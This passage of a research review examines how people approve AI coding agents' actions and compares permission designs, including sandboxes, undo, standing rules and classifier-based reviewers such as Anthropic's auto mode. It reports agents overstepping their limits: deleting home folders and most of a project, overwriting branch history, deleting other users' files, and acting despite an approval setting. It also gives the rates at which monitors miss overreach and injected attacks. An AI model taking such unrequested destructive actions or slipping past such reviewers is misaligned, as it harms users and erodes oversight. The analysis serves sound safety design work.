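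*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a trial of permission designs, in which people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond their task.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 others. Of these, 107 answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

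| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check which file a request names | 31.8% |
| They look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This sounds like habituation, though the interviewee may also have learned that the requests were harmless. Others gave reasons that have little to do with attention. One was often in a rush to deliver something. Another said that careful reading would defeat the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Three paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment that limited the damage it could do, which may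 be reasonable.

People also said they check some requests more carefully than others. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it could explain how someone can approve most prompts almost automatically and still catch some dangerous ones. But users have to notice what kind of request they are looking at. For example, more than half of the respondents said they would never grant root access (full control of the computer), but that rule protects them only if they read enough of the prompt to recognize a request for root access.

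The survey probably makes people look more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues think 33.6% underestimates how many have become less careful. Habituation is a reason to agree, because people can't report a loss of attention they haven't noticed. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked about permissions in general, 70% said they paid close attention, although fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully. People can sincerely think they are attentive because they stop at requests that look odd, without knowing how many odd ones they have missed.

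The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. The exact share of respondents who gave each reason matters less than the range of reasons. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a preference for automatic approval. A developer who approves thirty similar commands while rushing to meet a deadline may not have decided to let the agent run the next one without asking.

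### Commands that hide their effects

Even a user who reads a whole prompt may not learn what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports included agents overwriting source code, deleting home folders and leaking passwords. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in a loss the user could not fully recover from.

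The researchers found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched approval off, which developers call "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"). In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports fell into both groups, and most of the 290 had other causes as well, such as a model that misunderstood its task.

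A command can be uninformative because it names a program without describing what the program will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py. The file might install a harmless library or delete the user's documents, and the prompt would look the same. To find out, the user would have to read the file and any other files it runs.

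The hidden instructions may come from outside her project. "cargo build" is the standard command for compiling a program written in the language Rust. If the project uses a library that an attacker has tampered with, the command can run the attacker's script, which could copy the key she uses to log in to other computers. A developer might type "cargo build" dozens of times a day, so a request to run it would not seem unusual.

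In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The command line treats an unquoted "~" as shorthand for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead. Someone who had asked it to remove the stray file could have read the command and thought it was correct.

Long commands cause the opposite problem. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from OpenAI's agent Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The agent wrote a short script that checked whether the file existed, made the change, then searched for both the old and the new word. The script looks intimidating, but it only edits one file. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", the command that makes the edit. Because that command can edit any file the agent has access to, a user who accepted might allow far more than the one change she meant to approve.

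These reports are evidence that bad or missing approvals do real damage, but they don't measure how often. They cover only cases that someone noticed and chose to publish, and few people would post about a prompt they read and refused. The reports are also weaker evidence of habituation than the total of 105 suggests. A user who has switched approval off doesn't see the prompts, so she can't be approving them unread. The study has no separate category for users who overlooked a clear prompt, and people may be reluctant to admit publicly that they did.

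Zhong and colleagues argue that too many prompts with too little information lead people to turn approval off. In one of the reports, for example, a Cursor user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had also covered files unrelated to the duplicates.

Uninformative prompts also give users less reason to read. If a user reads "python3 setup.py" and still can't tell whether it is safe, she has wasted two seconds. After enough prompts like this, she may stop reading the informative ones too, such as a request to delete a named folder.

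## How delay and unreliability together change the cost of checking

Two seconds spent reading an approval prompt are wasted if the user learns nothing, but they are a bargain if she stops a command that would have deleted her work. Leaving aside good requests that she refuses by mistake, reading pays when

chance the request is wrong × chance that reading reveals this × loss avoided > cost of reading

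Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's requests are wrong, that a user would spot 60% of those by reading them, and that each wrong approval takes 30 minutes to repair. Reading a request then saves an average of 5.4 seconds of repair time (0.005 × 0.6 × 1,800). A user who can read a request in three seconds should read them all. If reading takes ten seconds, she saves time by approving everything unread and repairing the occasional mistake. But if a wrong approval takes an eight-hour working day to repair, it is worth spending up to 86 seconds reading each request.

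When prompts name a script without showing what it does, a reader might spot only 5% of the wrong requests. If a repair takes 30 minutes, reading each request then saves less than half a second on average.

A user can apply this rule to each request only if she can tell requests apart before reading them. Suppose that 99 of every 100 prompts are for folder listings, where reading saves nothing, and one is for a deletion that has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case she would lose a working day. With the same 60% chance of spotting an error, reading the deletion prompt saves 173 seconds on average. If she could recognise that prompt at a glance, she would spend five seconds reading it and skip the rest. If all the prompts look alike, however, reading any one of them takes five seconds and saves only 1.7 on average, so she does better to read none. Prompts that look alike can therefore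 lead even a fully attentive person to approve a dangerous request unread.

Delay lengthens any check that needs the tool. If a user checks an agent's work by having it run a test that takes 20 seconds, the check isn't worth making in the first example, where it saves 5.4 seconds. If 2% of the agent's actions were wrong, the check would save 21.6 seconds and just be worth the wait. A delay can therefore stop users from checking a reliable tool even when it wouldn't stop them from checking a less reliable one.

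### Why a slow rerun discourages refusal

Reading a request helps only if the user is willing to refuse it. Suppose she is still unsure after reading one. Approving it risks 30 minutes of repair, while refusing it means waiting for the agent to try again, even if the request was fine. Refusing saves time on average only if the chance that the request is wrong is greater than the rerun time divided by the repair time. With a 20-second rerun, that threshold is about 1%, so a slight doubt is enough reason to refuse. With a 10-minute rerun, it is 33%, so she would save time on average by approving a request she thinks has a 25% chance of being wrong.

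Barber and Lucas's telephone clerks had a reason to be careful when the system was slow, because a mistake meant another wait. But an agent's user has to wait again if she refuses, and she can avoid that wait, at least for now, by approving.

Delay seems to discourage people from asking a tool follow-up questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Congestion at the companies running the models made some answers slower than others of the same length from the same model. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of a little over 20%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of waits. The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

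Tan and colleagues found no such effect, but their participants had tasks to finish, while visitors to compar:IA could leave. Many of the missing questions probably had nothing to do with checking, but some may have been requests for a source.

### Evidence that people weigh the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. They use *overreliance* to mean accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had generally found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed biases in how people think. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that checking those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the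 task alone.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

People who saw only the answer overrelied on it more in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50), where following a line was far easier than solving the maze. Describing the path in words, such as "left, up, right", was no better than giving no explanation. In a small extra test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted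 a wrong answer.

These results alone don't show that people chose how much effort to make, because someone who tries hard to solve a large maze and fails may also accept the AI's answer. The fourth study helps separate the two explanations because it changed only the reward. The same people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent, so they must have been able to check more carefully than they did for 1 cent. In the fifth study, people gave up more of their possible pay for a highlighted path than for a written one.

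The experiments support the parts of the reading rule about the effort of checking and the loss it avoids. They provide less evidence about delay and reliability, because the AI's accuracy stayed at 80% and checking required mental effort rather than waiting. The explanations were also unusually good. A real AI model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, with nothing as obvious as a wall to reveal the error.

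Making AI output easier to check doesn't necessarily make the checks more effective. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they also saw either relevant passages or an explanation written by a language model. But compared with people who had only the document, those who saw passages accepted the AI's answers less often, while those who saw explanations accepted them more often. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

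### Where to place checks in a long task

When a task has many steps, the user also has to decide when to check. If she checks after every step, she spends much of her time confirming correct work. If she checks only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled every step after it.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. The participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. Zhou and colleagues call these four stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time spent on all four.

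Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right and next checks after step *j*. She spends time confirming the result. If it is right, she continues from *j*. If it is wrong and the first error is at step *m*, she inspects each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, explains the correction, and waits while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The redone steps may contain new errors, so she then continues from step *m* − 1, the last one she knows is right. If every step takes equally long to confirm, inspect, correct and redo, the expected time is

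*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step, *f* the time to explain a correction and *r* the time to redo one step. The sum covers every possible position of the first error, from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onwards with the best choice of later checks, and is zero after the final check. A computer can work backwards from the last step to find the best schedule. The model leaves out the agent's first run, which takes the same time under any schedule. In the full version, times and error rates can also differ between steps.

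For a two-step task, let each step have a 90% chance of being right, let confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time, and ignore the time for explaining corrections. If the user already knows that step 1 is right, the expected time to finish is *V*(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*(1)), or 1.33. With a single check at the end, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.1 and at step 2 with probability 0.09. If she keeps to the same schedule after an error, the expected time *T* is

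*T* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *T*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33)

which gives 1.88. The table compares this with checking after each step, and shows what happens when the agent is slower or more reliable.

| Chance each step is right | Time to redo a step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 90% | 20 | 8.21 | 6.89 |
| 99% | 20 | 1.66 | 2.44 |

(If the user can switch to the better schedule after an error, as the full model allows, 2.67 becomes 2.59 and 8.21 becomes 8.08.)

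The extra check saves time overall when the agent is slow, because catching an error at step 1 saves the agent from redoing step 2 as well. It takes more time than it saves when the agent is fast, or when it is slow but very reliable. In this example, the check saves time only if redoing a step takes more than *p*²/(1 − *p*) units, where *p* is the chance that a step is right. That threshold is about 8 units when *p* is 90% and 98 units when it is 99%, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors would have to be about twelve times slower before the extra check was worthwhile.

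Delay therefore makes an early check more valuable, because there is more work to lose, but it also makes a user who has doubts more reluctant to have the agent redo its work. The model includes only the first effect, since its users always correct the errors they find.

### A trial with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

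People took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took without them. They spent more time confirming results, but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to consider. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

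Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Some who disliked checking only at the end said they hadn't known where to start looking for the error.

The trial probably overstates how much time intermediate checks would save in practice. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, and the seventh was an extra run outside the paired comparisons. In a run without errors, the checks only add time. Suppose they add 20 seconds to such a run and save 36 seconds in a run with an error. They would then save time overall only if more than about 36% of runs contained an error.

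The trial also compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so a simpler rule, such as checking every four steps, might have done as well. In the researchers' simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks, so most of the benefit may come from making about the right number of checks.

### Missed errors, lasting damage and better agents

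In the model, every check succeeds. But people missed an error in 5 of the 40 tasks in the researchers' first study, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often missed defects in code they had tested. In the two-step example, 19% of tasks contain an error at 90% reliability. If the final check misses the error in 40% of these tasks, at least 7.6% of all tasks end with an error but count as correct in the model.

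*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) presents a scheduling model that uses a number between 0 and 1 for how much error remains after a person reviews the work. Users can set this number by how effective they feel their own reviews are, but that may not help much if they misjudge their reviews, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did. A fixed number also leaves out any habituation as checks accumulate.

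Zhou and colleagues also assume in their model that the agent can redo any step. The user checks a step after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the step sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file. They acknowledge this and suggest that future versions of the model could count money and risk as well as time, and require a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

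The model counts all the time the agent spends redoing work as time the user loses. A user who answers email during a rerun loses less than that, so checking early saves her less time. But she also has to come back for every check and remember what the agent was doing, and the model leaves out that effort too.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues had in mind agents that are now out of date. They cite success rates of about 30% on multi-step benchmarks and mention models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are far less capable than the agents of late 2026. The simulated agents in their trial got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time. At those rates, only about a third of tasks would have been free of errors. The researchers also calculated that the best schedule for a 16-step image-editing task has a check after nearly every step when each step is right 70% of the time or less, but only one check,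 at the end, when each step is right 99% of the time.

Checking once at the end may be best when a reliable agent does a short task that is easy to redo. On longer tasks, intermediate checks can be worthwhile even with a reliable agent, because small chances of error at each step add up.

### Experiments that vary delay and reliability together

No experiment appears to have varied both an AI agent's delay and its error rate and measured how often people check its work or how many errors they catch, though a few come close.

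Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, varied the speed and quality of an algorithm's advice on simple visual tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to compare its way of estimating with their own. This is good evidence that delay and quality can interact, but the participants could do the task themselves and didn't have to choose between approving a doubtful action and waiting again.

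*Algorithm Reliance* describes a laboratory experiment in which people served simulated customers with an algorithm's help. It varied the algorithm's quality and how fast customers arrived, so the time pressure came from the customers, not from a slow tool. People followed the advice more when the algorithm was better and when they were busier. Those with both the better algorithm and the heavier load increasingly defaulted to its advice as the experiment went on. This fits the reading rule, since checking is less useful when the algorithm is better and keeps more customers waiting when there is a queue. However, relying on the better algorithm also improved people's recommendations in this experiment.

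Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, varied a chatbot's speed, its failure rate and the wait for a human agent after it failed. Participants chose between the chatbot and queuing for a human, then sat through some of the resulting waits in real time. They chose the chatbot less often as its speed, its failure rate or the wait after a failure got worse. They also chose it less often than they would have if they were only minimising their expected wait, partly because they disliked uncertain waits and being passed from one stage to another. Participants were choosing whom to ask, not checking an answer, but if people feel the same about waiting for AI agents, they may not choose a schedule that minimises expected time, like Zhou and colleagues'.

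## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

If only one approval prompt in a hundred is worth reading, a designer can try to remove the other ninety-nine. There are six common ways to do this, and many products combine several.

| Method | What the person still decides | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| List of safe actions | Anything not on the list | Listed commands that do unexpected harm |
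| Sandbox (a closed environment that limits damage) | Any action that reaches outside it | Damage to whatever is inside it |
| Sorting by reversibility and harm | Actions that are harmful or hard to undo | Actions in the wrong class |
| Undo in place of confirmation | Whether to reverse an action afterwards | Harm that nobody notices in time, or that cannot be reversed |
| Standing rules | The rules, and any case they leave open | Rules that are too broad for the case at hand |
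| Review by a second model | Very little, unless the model keeps refusing | Overreach that the model mistakes for something the user wanted |

### Lists, sandboxes and sorting by harm

A list of safe actions works best for tools that can't change anything, such as a text search. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a system that checks rules forbidding actions first, then rules allowing them, and leaves the remaining decisions to a person. But rules that allow actions often match only the first word of a command, so a developer who lists Python commands as safe has also approved any script the agent writes in Python. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had done this. One settings file allowed a command that starts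 another agent with approvals switched off.

A sandbox limits the files and network connections an agent can reach, whatever command it runs. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but must ask before doing anything else. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this reduces approvals with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so a person would have had to approve only 720. The agent can still ruin the files in its own folder, though. Anthropic also notes that users must configure each new capability, and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, advises users to adjust the sandbox first when too many ordinary actions need review.

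Designers can also sort actions by where they take place. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can freely edit files in the user's project and data folders. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because doing so could change their own permission settings. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

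Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes by how far a person can reverse them. The mildest class covers actions that change nothing, and the strictest includes unknown tools and anything that discloses information to outsiders. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing ordinary tasks and found that their system would have shown 1,904 prompts, about as many as the 1,895 from a simpler rule of asking before every change. But in 29 other runs, where an attacker had manipulated the agent, their system would have prompted the user about the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simpler rule. All 11 of the additional prompts came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

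Reviewers can disagree about which class an action belongs to. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the original ones for only 75 and were stricter for 67. One source of disagreement was whether an action counts as a disclosure if it also sends someone a notification.

### Undo in place of confirmation

Undo lets a person decide whether to keep an action after she has seen what it did. Unlike a confirmation prompt, it protects her even if she approved the action by accident or out of habit. But she has to notice the problem, so undo does little against silent defects.

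Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true undo. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email that has reached its recipient fails the last condition, even if the sender can delete it.

Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. In one experiment, someone else edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased that person's work. A more careful method kept both people's changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

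Few agent systems offer undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way of reversing actions in only 27 of 435 works. *POLAR* (2026) presents a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the user the steps before she approves the action. When an action can't be undone, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the user so and offering the closest alternative, such as a follow-up email.

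In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) suggests that reversible actions could run after a short countdown unless the user cancels. That would suit someone who is watching, but many people do something else while an agent works, so they would miss the countdown and have to rely on undoing the action later.

### How Anthropic's auto mode works

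Anthropic combines several of these methods in *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions in place of the user. It launched as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. An action passes through up to five steps:

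1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Tools that only read or search run at once, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can edit the project's files without a check, because the developer can review the changes through version control.
3. **A fast classifier.** A model judges everything else, including most commands, web requests and edits outside the project. It gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
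4. **A slower classifier.** If the fast check flags an action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. **A block.** The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could plant instructions. Without this information, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it guessed.

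Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial actions.

| Test | Fast classifier alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

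In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

If one action in a thousand is overreach, then out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten overreaching ones and wrongly block about 40 others. If each block prompted the user, they would see five false alarms for every real one. But the agent responds to most blocks by trying another approach, so the false alarms give the user little reason to start dismissing warnings.

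### Comparison with careful and careless people

Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approval off, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. The 52 actions can't be used to estimate how many a careful person would have caught. Some were in the test because an employee had refused them, and the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

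Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode directly with human testers. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed the other 11%.

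The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits habituation, but most people approved the command even at the start, so habituation can't be the main reason for the approvals. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have thought that nothing could go wrong. A plainly dangerous command in the middle of an unrelated task may also be easier for a classifier to catch than an action that goes slightly too far. The study is good evidence that auto mode does better than careless approval, but it doesn't compare auto mode with people who review each command carefully.

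Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Another model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These sessions are closer to everyday use, but the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged.

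After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%. This result does not replace the 17% figure, because the attacks were artificial and more malicious than ordinary overreach.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, uses a second agent to judge requests to leave the sandbox. In the illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of 720 requests. After the seven refusals, the working agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In a separate test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security and does not see what an agent does inside the sandbox.

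An independent test was much less favourable to both companies. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave agents requests that did not fully state the limits of the task. In one, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but it tried to delete someone else's as well.

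| Reviewer | Overreaching actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the reviewers blocked overreaching actions significantly more often than permitted ones, and using a stronger model did not reliably help. The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same overreaching actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones.

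The agents improved even more than their reviewers. In 384 fresh attempts with the limits stated, the agents never proposed an overreaching action. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user may forget one, or not realise that she needs to state it.

The tasks were ambiguous by design, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the reviewers fail in ordinary use. They do show how a person can help, because a user usually knows whether she meant her own files or everyone's, while a second model has to guess if she didn't say. A careful user could have refused many of these actions if the approval prompt had shown her whose files they were.

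Having a model review actions can also leave people unsure what they are still responsible for. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that five commercial agents often offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. When the researchers set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. Someone relying on that setting could reasonably assume that the chatbot had not acted because it had not asked for approval.

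### Standing rules and Yan's trial

A standing rule lets a person decide once, in advance, whether to allow a kind of action. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to cover every command in a language such as Python.

Yan tested standing rules on people who might be less tempted to do this. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

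One group approved every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The model could not refuse any action. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

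| | Approval of every action (34 people) | Model review (44 people) | Standing rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time.

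The rules did little because people set 81.4% of them to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and people usually approved the prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the tasks. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category and 10 chose "never". Keeping the choice open was reasonable because they did not know what would come up that day.

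### Why fewer prompts did not bring closer reading

The approval rate of 66.8% partly reflects who saw the prompts. People who distrusted a kind of action could set it to "never", so those who still saw prompts about it were probably more willing to approve. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall. Including automatic decisions, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

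Participants may have had little fatigue to relieve, because each session had only 18 prompts over about 11 minutes, while a coding agent can produce hundreds. The trial therefore doesn't test whether cutting 200 prompts to 20 would restore someone's attention.

Fewer prompts also don't make each decision easier. Seven of every ten prompts in the model review group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that saw everything. The model review group still refused slightly less of the overreach, which suggests that overreach isn't easier to spot when it is common. The prompts described each action without indicating whether it was part of the task, so someone could read about the lounge pass closely and approve it because they liked the idea.

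Some of these approvals may not have been errors. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of the people who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users might be glad of it. Approving the permanent deletion of an old timesheet is harder to defend, and 59% of those who saw that prompt under standing rules approved it. People who set a category to "ask" may also have felt that they had already taken precautions, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

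Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more people only for the standing rules group, which was smaller than the others. These later recruits could have differed from the rest, but they did not create the effect, because standing rules also blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action among the 94 people from the first stage. A more serious limitation is that the day was simulated, so nobody could lose money or files. With only one short session, the study also couldn't test whether people would improve their rules after a bad experience.

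A system could instead learn rules from a user's past choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used the answers of 205 people to predict which data they would let an agent share. The predictions matched people's choices 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when the system was confident. But the researchers also found that people often shared too much or too little, and a system trained on careless approvals would repeat them automatically.

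### When to remove a prompt and when to keep it

The case for removing prompts is that many add little protection. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier allowed. Having a careless person review the commands it allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Prompts can also lead people to choose less safe settings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

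But a missed error does much more harm when nobody can reverse it. Suppose that a team's agents attempt 100 irreversible actions a week, such as payments or deletions without a backup, and that one of them is overreach. A classifier that misses 17% of overreach would let one such action through about every six weeks. If someone also spent ten seconds reading each request and caught 60% of the classifier's misses, one would get through about every 15 weeks. The reading would take about 17 minutes a week, which is worth it if a miss could destroy a customer database. If the reader caught only 5% of the misses, as Anthropic's testers did, one would still get through about every six weeks.

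Approval prompts are therefore worth keeping only for serious, irreversible actions, and only if someone will read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For reversible work in a sandbox, a second model and a good undo function are probably better than a prompt that the user approves by habit.

A team can gradually remove approval prompts as evidence builds up, but the evidence has to concern the same kind of action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble. That record may justify letting the agent restart the service without approval, but it isn't evidence that the agent can safely replace the service's passwords and keys.

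## Designing prompts and reviews that people read

Once a designer has removed the prompts that aren't worth reading, most of the rest concern serious, irreversible actions. People may still approve these prompts out of habit. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing how a prompt looks, making people do something with its contents, slowing them down, and explaining more clearly what the action would do.

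### Warnings that change their appearance

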